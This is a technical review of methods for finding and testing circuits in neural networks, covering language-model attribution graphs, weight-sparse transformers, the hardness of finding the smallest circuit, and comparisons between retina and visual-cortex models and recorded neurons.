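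Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on a version of the same model. Their method selected 257 units, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups that Lindsey's team had found in Haiku, and changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. Their results show that a response can depend on few units, but this doesn't mean that each unit has one meaning. For example, one of the units that promoted "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Someone still has to work out what such a unit contributes in a particular prompt, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

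*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that handles images and text, and human experts pick out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces 86 targets in an image generator, checks the graphs by removing features from the original model, and reports accuracy comparable to the language-model results. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs only of what differs between two related models.

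### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can make circuits easier to isolate by training a model to have few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

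The group wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible and held the rest at their mean activity, while the model still gave the right token a probability of roughly 86 per cent. A node is one hidden unit, one attention channel, or one place where a layer takes from or adds to the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

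The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention channel uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth from the average number of opening brackets per token. If two brackets appear among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, but among 40 tokens it is only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the circuit would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Using the circuit to predict a failure on new inputs provides stronger evidence than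 a match on the original task.

Weight sparsity also helps with circuits that apply to many prompts. In a transcoder, many large weights connect features that are never active together, which makes a general wiring diagram hard to read. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls zeroing the weights a straightforward way to avoid such connections, though at "a terrible cost". According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and use than ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model improves both, but the group had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

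They therefore tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, with trained "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This approach worked for two simple tasks, though the effect was weaker in the second.

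### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then set a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Removing a particular combination of nodes can evidently create a behaviour that the complete model doesn't have.

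Another test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs met the standard. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people were of the same sex, although the full model usually chose correctly.

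These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros rather than their mean values. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that means would have been more faithful. With means, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight, find where this changes the model's predictions in a large body of text, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then test the rule on new text. For the weight to pass, restoring it only where the rule applies must recover at least 75 per cent of its effect, and restoring it only elsewhere must recover no more than 25 per cent. In the OpenAI model, 15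 per cent of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model, 1.5 per cent in its ordinary counterpart and 0.4 per cent in another ordinary model. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description.

### Differences from models of the retina and visual cortex

The general procedure applies to language models almost unchanged. Fixing the attention pattern is similar to using effective weights in the retina studies, because both give a simple sum that is valid for only one stimulus.

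Scale makes the search much harder. Researchers can try every combination of the retina model's eight first-layer channels, but not of 30 million features. Sentences also have no symmetry that would let many features share one score. Researchers therefore rely more on approximate scores and on labels written by people or other language models.

Attention has no counterpart in the retina model, where each unit always takes input from the same places. In a transformer, the prompt determines which tokens exchange information, so a full explanation has to cover this routing as well as the signals. Gao's group can include the routing because attention in a sparse model uses few channels.

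Researchers also have no known wiring to compare a language model's traced circuit with. Retina researchers could check their circuit for latency coding against drug experiments. For language models, the nearest substitute is a small artificial network with a known mechanism, and a method that works on it may fail on a large model. But a researcher can change any single component of a language model and rerun the same prompt, whereas a drug such as strychnine blocks a whole class of signals across the retina.

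## Testing whether the subcircuit is sufficient, minimal and unique

A search ends with a list of parts that supposedly produce the target's response. The list can be wrong because selecting the highest-scoring units can miss some that the target needs, and pruning can activate units that were silent in the full network. Even a correct list may be longer than necessary, or one of many that work equally well. Researchers can check for most of these problems by rerunning the network with different parts removed.

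### Five tests

The first test is to run the subcircuit alone, with its original weights and every other part set to its replacement value, and compare the target's response with its response in the full network. A second run repeats the comparison with a different replacement value. A subcircuit that fails this test is not sufficient, even if its parts scored highly.

The next test is to remove the subcircuit from the full network and leave the rest running. If the target stops responding, the network depended on those parts. This is weak evidence for the subcircuit on its own, because removing any group of units that blocks every route from the image to the target would have the same effect. If the target keeps responding, the subcircuit may still be a good explanation, since the network may have a second route to the same response.

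Next, we return to the subcircuit alone and remove its parts one at a time. If removing a part makes no difference, we leave it out and test the remaining parts again. It is also worth removing pairs, because two parts can cancel each other and a subcircuit of 12 parts has only 66 pairs.

Testing random subcircuits of the same size shows how hard the success criterion is to meet. Each should have the same number of parts in each layer as the chosen subcircuit and at least one path from the image to the target, or it will fail for trivial reasons. There are only 56 ways to choose three of the retina model's eight first-layer channels, so a researcher could test them all and count how many match the full model as well as the chosen three.

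A large network has too many subcircuits to test them all, so we test a random sample. If none of 100 random subcircuits passes, we can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all such subcircuits would. This is good evidence that the match is not due to luck, but little evidence that the subcircuit is unique. Hamblin and colleagues had about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels, and 3 per cent of that is more than 10⁴² subcircuits.

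The last test uses stimuli that were not used in the search. If the search used a flash, the test could vary its brightness and duration. If it used a moving bar, the test could vary its speed and position. Some of the new stimuli should barely activate the target in the full network, because a subcircuit that responds to everything would pass a test made up only of effective stimuli. A subcircuit for one response doesn't have to work for every stimulus, but the researcher should find out which ones it fails on.

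### Four kinds of minimality

Removing parts one at a time can show that each part is necessary while all the others are present, but a much smaller subcircuit may still exist. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four forms of minimality. The weakest comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four forms with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. All of them take only the values 0 and 1:

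v₁ = x₂  
v₂ = v₃ = x₁  
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂  
v₆ = 0

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Nodes v₂ and v₃ always cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, and v₆ contributes nothing, so the output always equals x₂. A selection of nodes is faithful if the output still equals x₂ for all four possible inputs when the other nodes are set to 0. Of the 64 possible selections, 16 are faithful.

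| Form | Requirement for a faithful selection | Example | Selections that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the match | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks the match | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful selection has fewer parts | v₁ | 1 |

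The full set of six is only quasi-minimal because v₆ can be removed. In the second example, removing v₂ alone leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. The third example works because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂, and neither node gives this result alone. It is still twice as large as v₁, which is sufficient by itself.

Hadad and colleagues mistakenly use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output.

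The same problem arises in ordinary networks with excitation and inhibition. Another of their examples has three hidden units and an input x between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

The first two units cancel, so the output is x. Removing either the first or the third unit gives 0, and removing the second gives 2x. The whole network is therefore locally minimal, although the third unit is enough on its own. We could detect this by removing units in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 288 parts that Tanaka and colleagues scored for a moving bar form 41,328 pairs.

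### What a step-by-step search can guarantee

Many search methods are versions of a greedy algorithm that starts with the full network and goes through its parts in a fixed order, usually from the last layer to the first, though the order can affect the result. The algorithm removes each part and puts it back if the remaining circuit is no longer faithful.

One pass tests each part once, but a part that was essential early in the pass may no longer be needed once others are removed. Repeating the passes until nothing changes guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

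Adolfi and colleagues describe a much faster search that guarantees only quasi-minimality. It lists the parts in order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search removes more of the list, and if not, it removes less. It keeps halving the range until it finds a point where the circuit is faithful but removing the next part on the list would make it unfaithful. For the 10,368 first-layer units of the retina model, this takes about 14 tests. One greedy pass takes 10,368 tests, and repeated passes can take up to 54 million.

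None of these methods is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit. In the XOR network, the greedy algorithm removes v₆ and then stops, because removing any other single node breaks the match. It ends with five nodes when one would be enough.

A single greedy pass guarantees subset-minimality if the standard of success is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some part P. When the algorithm tested P, the current circuit included everything in that smaller circuit, so it would have been faithful without P, and the algorithm would have removed P. Since P is still there, no such smaller circuit exists.

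Monotonicity often fails when a network contains inhibition, because restoring an inhibitory unit can silence a target neuron that was responding correctly. Anani and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where a circuit's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as they added channels. A small circuit could therefore pass an accuracy threshold that a larger circuit containing it failed.

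Hadad and colleagues give a condition that guarantees monotonicity. The circuit must match the full network for every stimulus in a region, whatever values the removed parts take within the range that stimuli from the same region or a larger one can produce. The circuit then still matches after a part is restored, because the test already covered any value that part can take.

The condition also requires that any value of one part can occur with any value of another, which is a strong assumption. It fails in the example with two cancelling units, because both units always have the same activity. Units in a trained network that respond to the same edge will also tend to rise and fall together.

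### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the faithfulness standard is monotonic, these are exactly the groups whose removal makes the full network fail that standard.

Suppose units A, B and C each have an activity of 1 and feed a target with a bias of −2 through weights of 1, 1 and 2. A circuit counts as faithful if the target fires. The target stops firing if C is removed, or if A and B are both removed, so {C} and {A, B} are blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each. The smallest sets that do so are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the smallest faithful circuits.

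In a larger network, the algorithm tests removing single parts, then pairs, then groups of three. After each round, it calculates the smallest selection that includes at least one part from every blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this selection. If the selection is itself faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit. Otherwise, the search continues with larger groups.

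Hadad and colleagues tried this on a network with 34 units that recognises handwritten digits. Checking groups of up to three units took as many as 6,579 tests per image. In some runs, the greedy algorithm's circuit was the same size as the lower limit, which proved that no smaller circuit existed. In others it was larger than the limit, and the best circuit could be smaller by at most the difference.

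### Proving a match across a range of stimuli

A test on a few images can't rule out a mismatch on slightly different ones, but formal verification can. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output. For example, if a unit's only input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its weight is 2 and its bias is −1, then its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases.

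To compare a circuit with the full network, Hadad and colleagues joined the two into one large network with a shared input and used the verifier to check whether their outputs could differ by more than the tolerance. They ran two versions of the greedy algorithm, each time on three images from the same class. One version removed a part if the circuit still matched the full network on those three images. The other removed it only if the verifier could prove a match for every image in the surrounding region. For the MNIST handwritten digits, that region included every image that differed from one of the three by no more than 0.01 in any pixel.

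| Network and number of parts | Circuits from the three-image test that held across the region | Average size, three-image test | Average size, verified | Time in seconds, three-image test and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 34 units | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 and 612 |
| Small photographs, 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 and 2,971 |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 and 991 |
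| Aircraft runways, 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

All the verified circuits were guaranteed to hold across the region because the algorithm accepted a removal only with a proof. Requiring proofs added little to the circuits' size. For the digits, the verified circuits contained most of the units in the ordinary circuits and about four others.

The 19.2 per cent figure may understate how well the circuits work in practice, because a circuit failed if even one image in the region produced too large a difference, and such images may be rare. The result also depends on the standard of success. The main test compared the scores for the correct digit, but 73 per cent of the ordinary circuits passed when they only had to keep that digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin.

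A guarantee over a wider region requires a larger circuit. When the pixels of the digits could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the ordinary circuits met the guarantee, and the verified ones kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 units. A circuit that large explains little because it is almost the whole network.

Hadad and colleagues also took circuits found with zeros or means as replacement values and let the removed parts vary over the range of activities that slightly altered images would produce. For the digits, 58.0 per cent of the circuits found with zeros still matched, and 55.7 per cent of those found with means. For the small photographs, the figures were 46.4 and 33.3 per cent. Many of the circuits therefore worked only with the constants used to find them.

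A circuit can pass this second test without working alone, because the removed parts stay close to their normal activities and so still carry much of the signal. In an experiment that combined the two kinds of guarantee, one run returned a circuit with no parts. Isolating a subcircuit in the sense used here requires giving the removed parts values that carry no information about the stimulus.

These circuits explain the outputs of classifiers, or the steering signal in the runway network, rather than the firing of a hidden unit. The same method could compare a model neuron's responses instead. The main obstacle is that verifiers still scale poorly to transformers and other large networks. In the retina model, a full-screen flash might be a practical place to start because it has only 40 brightness values, one for each time step.

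### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A better search algorithm would not entirely remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, in networks made of ordinary layers of units, deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single stimulus. Nobody knows an efficient method that always works for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

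Finding a circuit that works for every possible stimulus belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe is even harder. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one. The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers.

Several related tasks are also hard:

- finding a small group of units whose removal changes the output
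- finding a small group whose activities, copied from one stimulus to another, carry the response with them
- counting the minimal circuits in a network

A quasi-minimal circuit of any size, by contrast, is easy to find, as the halving method shows. Such a circuit reproduces the response and contains at least one essential part, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty explains much of the mixed record of automatic searches. An algorithm that removes one part at a time runs quickly, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

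The proofs concern the worst case, and a trained network could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. For the single-stimulus version, they suggest translating the problem into logical formulas, because programs that solve such formulas often work well in practice despite the same worst-case limits.

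Small problems, such as choosing among the retina model's eight first-layer channels, remain easy even if the general problem is hard in theory. So does the problem left after a search has cut a large network down to a dozen parts. Twelve parts have 4,096 subsets, and testing them all would show whether the subcircuit contains a smaller one that works. It would not reveal a smaller subcircuit that uses parts the search discarded.

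### Two equally small answers

Finding the smallest circuit would still not settle which parts explain the response. In the earlier example of two hidden units that can substitute for each other, the target's response is equivalent to

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

When both units are 1, removing just one changes nothing, and integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5. Either unit alone is enough, so {h₁} and {h₂} are both cardinally minimal, which is the strictest of the four standards, yet they share no units.

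This example also shows why the second of the five tests needs care. If a researcher removes {h₁} from the full network, the target still responds at full strength. {h₁} is therefore not necessary for the response, even though it is a sufficient and minimal subcircuit.

Adolfi and colleagues informally describe a necessary circuit as the units that belong to every sufficient circuit, but no unit here belongs to all of them. Under their weaker formal definition, a necessary circuit only has to share at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, and {h₁, h₂} does. A claim that some units are "necessary" should therefore state whether every one of them is required or only at least one.

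The number of minimal circuits can grow very quickly. If a response depends on ten pairs of units but needs only one unit from each pair, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits, all of the same size. A search returns one of them, and which one may depend only on the order in which it went through the units.

Different methods can also find different circuits for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery for language models. Even when researchers agree on the parts, they may disagree about what those parts compute. For example, inputs of 0 and 1 can't distinguish min(x₁, x₂), x₁ × x₂ and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), because all three functions give 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Setting both inputs to 0.5 would distinguish them, because they then give 0.5, 0.25 and 0 respectively.

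### Stability

If small changes to the stimuli produce a different circuit, the first circuit may reflect chance features of the sample. Anani and colleagues cite *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) as evidence that this happens in language models. The study scored connections with integrated gradients, and according to Anani and colleagues, its circuits changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

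Anani and colleagues' voting method addresses this kind of instability. In their main experiments on image classifiers, each run of the search leaves out each example with a probability of 60 per cent. A part enters the final circuit if the search selects it in more than 95 per cent of runs, after allowing for sampling error. They state that adding, removing or replacing one image is then guaranteed not to change the final circuit.

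Their proof supports a weaker guarantee. Replacing one image can affect only the 40 per cent of runs that include it, so a part selected in 95 per cent of runs might then be selected in only 55 per cent. The proof establishes that the part would still be selected in a majority of runs, but it would miss the 95 per cent threshold and drop out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images for classifiers, and up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts for some language tasks. The second number is larger because each run leaves out each prompt with a probability of 99 per cent, and so uses about one prompt on average. The number of changes covered depends only on the two percentages the researcher sets, not on the model.

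The practical results are more encouraging than the guarantee. Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again using different kinds of images of the same categories, such as objects in unusual surroundings. The circuits chosen by voting generally overlapped more with the original circuits than those found the ordinary way did. However, on a collection of images of unfamiliar objects, the overlap varied widely for both methods.

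A stable result is not necessarily unique. A search that always tries to remove h₂ first will return {h₁} every time, even though {h₂} would work equally well. If half the runs choose h₁ and the other half choose h₂, voting removes both because neither reaches 95 per cent, and the final circuit has no unit to drive the target. It is therefore important to run the final circuit alone after a vote, and to check whether parts that narrowly missed the threshold are substitutes for one another.

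### Compensation after a removal

Removing a part can also change what the remaining parts do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe examples from brains and language models. When researchers remove some of a transformer's attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to another.

In zebra finches, silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing immediately, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect does not isolate the region's own role.

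Removing a single unit can activate a silent substitute, just as pruning can, even though a network with fixed weights can't recover by learning. Suppose a target adds the activities of A and B. A has an activity of 2 and inhibits B, so B = ReLU(2 − A) = 0, and A produces the entire response of 2. If a researcher removes A, B rises to 2 and the response stays the same. The researcher could then conclude that A does not matter, although it was the only unit driving the target.

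Holding B at its original activity while removing A solves the problem, and the response falls to 0. The table compares this network with the earlier pair of interchangeable units and with a target that needs both inputs, ReLU(A + B − 1) with A and B at 1.

| Network | Full response | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A removed, B held at its original activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
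| Silent substitute | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one unit at a time distinguishes the third network from the other two. Removing both units together shows that the first two networks do depend on the pair. Only the last column shows whether both units contribute or one contributes while the other is an inactive backup.

Neuroscientists used a similar comparison to study how mice plan a movement. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of a region at the front of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that each half can maintain the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one half would have made that half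 seem unnecessary.

An effect that survives all these checks shows that a part matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what the part is thought to do and predicting which later activities will change, when, and which will stay the same. For example, if a unit is thought to end a burst, removing it should prolong the burst without changing its start.

### Reporting several subcircuits

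When several subcircuits pass the tests, a researcher can report all of them. One way to find them is to exclude each part of the first subcircuit in turn and search again. In the example with A, B and C, the first search might return {A, C}. Excluding A then leads to {B, C}, while excluding C finds no subcircuit that passes. The researcher can then report that the response needs C together with either A or B, which is more informative than reporting either subcircuit alone.

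This approach can miss members of the family because each search is only approximate. Running the searches in different orders and from different starting points helps. A family may also be too large to list, but it can often be described compactly. For example, "one unit from each of these ten pairs" covers all 1,024 circuits in the earlier example.

Another option is to describe the response at a level where the alternatives agree. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the general steps of a language model's computation can stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out. The retina analyses may be similar, since they assigned different channels to similar roles. A description such as "excitation followed by delayed inhibition" may hold for every member of the family, but it predicts less about the effect of removing a particular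 unit.

The researcher can remove some of the ambiguity by specifying a wider range of stimuli. For the target min(1, h₁ + h₂), a stimulus that raises both units to 1 leaves two minimal subcircuits, {h₁} and {h₂}. If the range also includes a stimulus that raises only h₁, then only {h₁} is minimal and works for both stimuli. Also adding a stimulus that raises only h₂ makes both units necessary.

Lowering the contrast can have the same effect. If a weaker version of the original stimulus raises each unit to 0.4, the full response is 0.8, but either unit alone produces only 0.4. The two units are interchangeable only when the stimulus is strong enough to saturate the target. A researcher who reports {h₁} should therefore give the contrast range over which it reproduces the response.

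## From a model's subcircuit to a claim about a real neuron

A subcircuit explains why a unit in a network responded. It also explains the recorded neuron's firing only if the neuron's own circuit works the same way, and a network can predict that firing accurately even if the two circuits work differently.

*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* is a good example of what prediction alone can achieve. A network trained on recordings from mouse retinas predicted that one type of ganglion cell, whose function physiologists were debating, responds best when green light dims and ultraviolet light brightens. New recordings confirmed this but did not test the network's hidden layers, because any network with the same output would have made the same prediction.

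To make a claim about a real neuron from a model's subcircuit, a researcher has to know which real cells the model's units stand for, how those cells affect the neuron, and how the neuron responds without them. For the retina, there is fairly good evidence on the first point and very little on the other two.

### Model channels and recorded interneurons

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained their networks only on the spikes of ganglion cells, so the training did not force the hidden units to resemble interneurons. To test whether they did anyway, the group used recordings of 43 interneurons from other salamander retinas. Seven were bipolar cells, 26 were amacrine cells, and 10 could have been either. A fine electrode inside each cell had measured its voltage in response to a flickering checkerboard, and the group showed the networks the same checkerboard.

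Each network has eight channels in each of its two convolutional layers, so every recorded cell had 16 candidate channels. The group searched all the channels at all positions for the unit whose activity correlated best with the cell's voltage. They used each unit's activity before its threshold, because the voltage in a bipolar cell's body has also not yet passed the strong threshold at the cell's output. Each recorded cell correlated highly with a particular channel, and only in one small part of the image. The main visible difference was that the model units had stronger surrounds, so light around the centre of the receptive field opposed the response more than it did in real cells.

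Two real cells of the same type don't respond identically, which limits how close any match can be. The group estimated this limit by comparing the recorded interneurons with one another. Because the cells were at different positions under the checkerboard, the researchers fitted a small model to each cell and used it to estimate how the cell would have responded at another cell's position. The best matches between two interneurons were about as close as the best matches between an interneuron and a channel. The published results are histograms without averages, so it's hard to judge how large any remaining gap is.

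The true ceiling may also be higher than this estimate. The retina has more than 50 kinds of interneuron, so many of the 43 cells probably had no other cell of their type in the set, and their best match was a cell of a different type. The small fitted models also add errors. However, the networks had an advantage in the search because each has 15,776 hidden units to choose from, although neighbouring units respond similarly.

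The reproducibility of the matches is more persuasive. Networks that started from different random weights matched the recorded cells about equally well. The channels that best matched real interneurons were also the ones most likely to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas. When the group tried networks with different numbers of channels, the channels that resembled real cells appeared first. An accidental resemblance would be unlikely to show these patterns, so predicting ganglion cells well probably requires something like these interneurons.

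However, the recordings test only a unit's activity, not its effective weight, which is the other factor in its attribution. They show that some real cell responds to light in much the same way as the channel. But a channel could match an amacrine cell perfectly and still excite the model neuron where the real cell inhibits the ganglion cell. The match also comes from responses to white noise, not to the flashes and moving bars whose subcircuits the group later described.

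The comparison also does not establish what kind of cell a channel represents. Some amacrine cells correlated highly with first-layer channels, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not assume that each layer corresponds to one class of cell. Yet both retina papers describe the circuit for the omitted stimulus response as a set of bipolar pathways, and an experimenter who took that literally might silence the wrong cells.

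### Where the wiring differs

Maheswaranathan and colleagues list several differences between their network and the retina:

| In the network | In the retina | Consequence for a subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| A unit can excite some targets and inhibit others | Most cells do only one or the other | One channel may stand for several types of cell |
| First-layer signals reach the output only through the second layer | Bipolar cells also contact ganglion cells directly | Some second-layer units may just relay signals |
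| Signals travel only forwards | Horizontal cells act back on the light-sensitive cells, and amacrine cells act on one another | Forward connections may be imitating feedback |
| Memory ends after 400 milliseconds | Some kinds of adaptation last longer | Slow effects are missing |

The group expects the missing direct path to matter only for analyses of the second layer, and their own analysis concentrates on the first. The difference in signs is more serious for anyone planning an experiment. If one channel represents both an excitatory cell type and an inhibitory one, removing it corresponds to silencing both types at once, and silencing either alone could have quite a different effect. The rule has exceptions in the retina, such as amacrine cells that inhibit through chemical synapses and excite through electrical ones. Even so, the group thinks a network obeying the rule would need more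 than eight channels per layer. A three-channel subcircuit might then grow to five or six.

The network's weights are also fixed, so it cannot include the weakening synapse that Ebert and colleagues propose to explain the omitted stimulus response. Maheswaranathan and colleagues have begun to add slow synaptic changes to their model, which could let it learn such a mechanism.

### Equal accuracy, different interiors

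Even when a network has realistic wiring, good prediction is weak evidence for its mechanism, because many different networks can predict the same recordings about equally well.

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, examined how different such networks can be. They trained digital twins of the primary visual cortex on recordings from three mice that moved freely around an arena. Each twin received five frames of video and predicted the neurons' next responses. All the twins had the same training data, objective and recurrent stage for combining frames. The only component the group varied was the visual encoder, which processes each frame. They tried eight encoders and trained each from three random starting points.

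They then froze the twins and tested how well a weighted sum of hidden activities could classify new stimuli. One task was to sort striped patterns into eight orientations, where chance is 12.5 per cent. The others were to detect a faint target and to tell which way a cloud of dots was drifting, where chance is a score of 0.5. The table shows two pairs of twins with similar accuracy.

| Encoder | Correlation with neural responses | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
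|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |

The first two twins predict almost equally well and score almost the same on two of the three tests, but orientation is much easier to read from one than from the other. In the second pair, RegNet does better on orientation, while AlexNet does better on contrast.

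Across the eight encoders, those that predicted more accurately still tended to do better on the tests, with correlations of 0.79 for orientation, 0.88 for contrast and 0.69 for motion. The motion correlation fell just short of statistical significance. Lima and colleagues present these as trends within one family of models.

I would not read the study as proof that the twins use different circuits for the same neuron, because nobody extracted any circuits from them.

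A readout measures what information is available in a layer, but the network may not use all of it. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where an object's category can be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The study still shows that two twins can be equally accurate and have clearly different hidden layers, so a subcircuit found in one may not exist in the other.

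### What agreement adds

One reply to this objection is that a subcircuit deserves more confidence if it agrees with what physiologists already know. The increase depends on how many rival explanations make the same prediction. Suppose a subcircuit implies that a certain drug will abolish a response, and the drug does. If 80 per cent of the plausible rivals imply the same thing, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the subcircuit by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. If 10 per cent do, it multiplies the odds by ten.

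Most of the drug evidence for the retina circuits is of the weaker kind. In *Rapid Neural Coding in the Retina with Relative Spike Latencies*, Gollisch and Meister (2008) tested the role of ON bipolar cells in latency coding by bathing salamander retinas in APB, a drug that stops these cells from responding to light. APB acts on all ON bipolar cells at once, so it can show that a response needs the ON pathway, but not whether the circuit has one type of ON cell or two. Researchers cited drug experiments as support for both the 2019 circuit for latency coding and the incompatible circuit that replaced it in 2023.

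If many networks trained from different random starting points arrive at the same subcircuit, their agreement shows that the data and the architecture together determined the solution, rather than luck. But it can't reveal an error that the architecture forces on every network. For example, retina models with fixed weights would all explain the omitted stimulus response without a weakening synapse, because none of them could contain one.

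Agreement between different architectures is therefore stronger evidence. Tanaka and colleagues suggested such a comparison in 2019, and the mismatches between the model and the retina can guide the choice of architectures. Researchers could fit one network whose units each have a single sign, another with a direct path from the first layer to the output, and another with synapses that adapt. A subcircuit that reappeared in all of them would not depend on the original model's simplifications. It would still be a hypothesis about the retina, and Hu and colleagues argue that only evidence from outside the model can show that the model and the retina correspond.

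### Lessons from lesions

The obvious way to test the claim outside the model is to silence the real cells and see what changes, but neuroscientists have learned to interpret such experiments cautiously. The standard cautionary example is the zebra finch study by Otchy and colleagues (2015), which Hu and colleagues cite. Suddenly silencing the song region disrupted the birds' song, but song eventually recovered after permanent damage to the region, so either experiment alone would have led to the opposite conclusion from the other about whether the region is essential for producing song.

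The immediate effect of suddenly silencing a region is misleading because it includes off-target effects on downstream circuits. Suppose a downstream neuron has a threshold of 5. It receives a constant input of 4 from region X and an input from region Y that varies with the song between 0 and 3. Silencing X leaves the neuron with an input of at most 3, so it stops firing, even though X carried no information about the song. If the neuron's threshold later falls to 1, it responds to the song as before.

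In a network, a researcher can avoid this problem by holding X at its mean instead of setting it to zero. No ordinary drug can do that to a living cell. A prediction for a silencing experiment should therefore come from a run in which the removed units output zero, even if mean values better showed which units carry information about the stimulus. If the response disappears when the units are set to zero but survives when they are held at their means, the silencing experiment is likely to produce an off-target effect.

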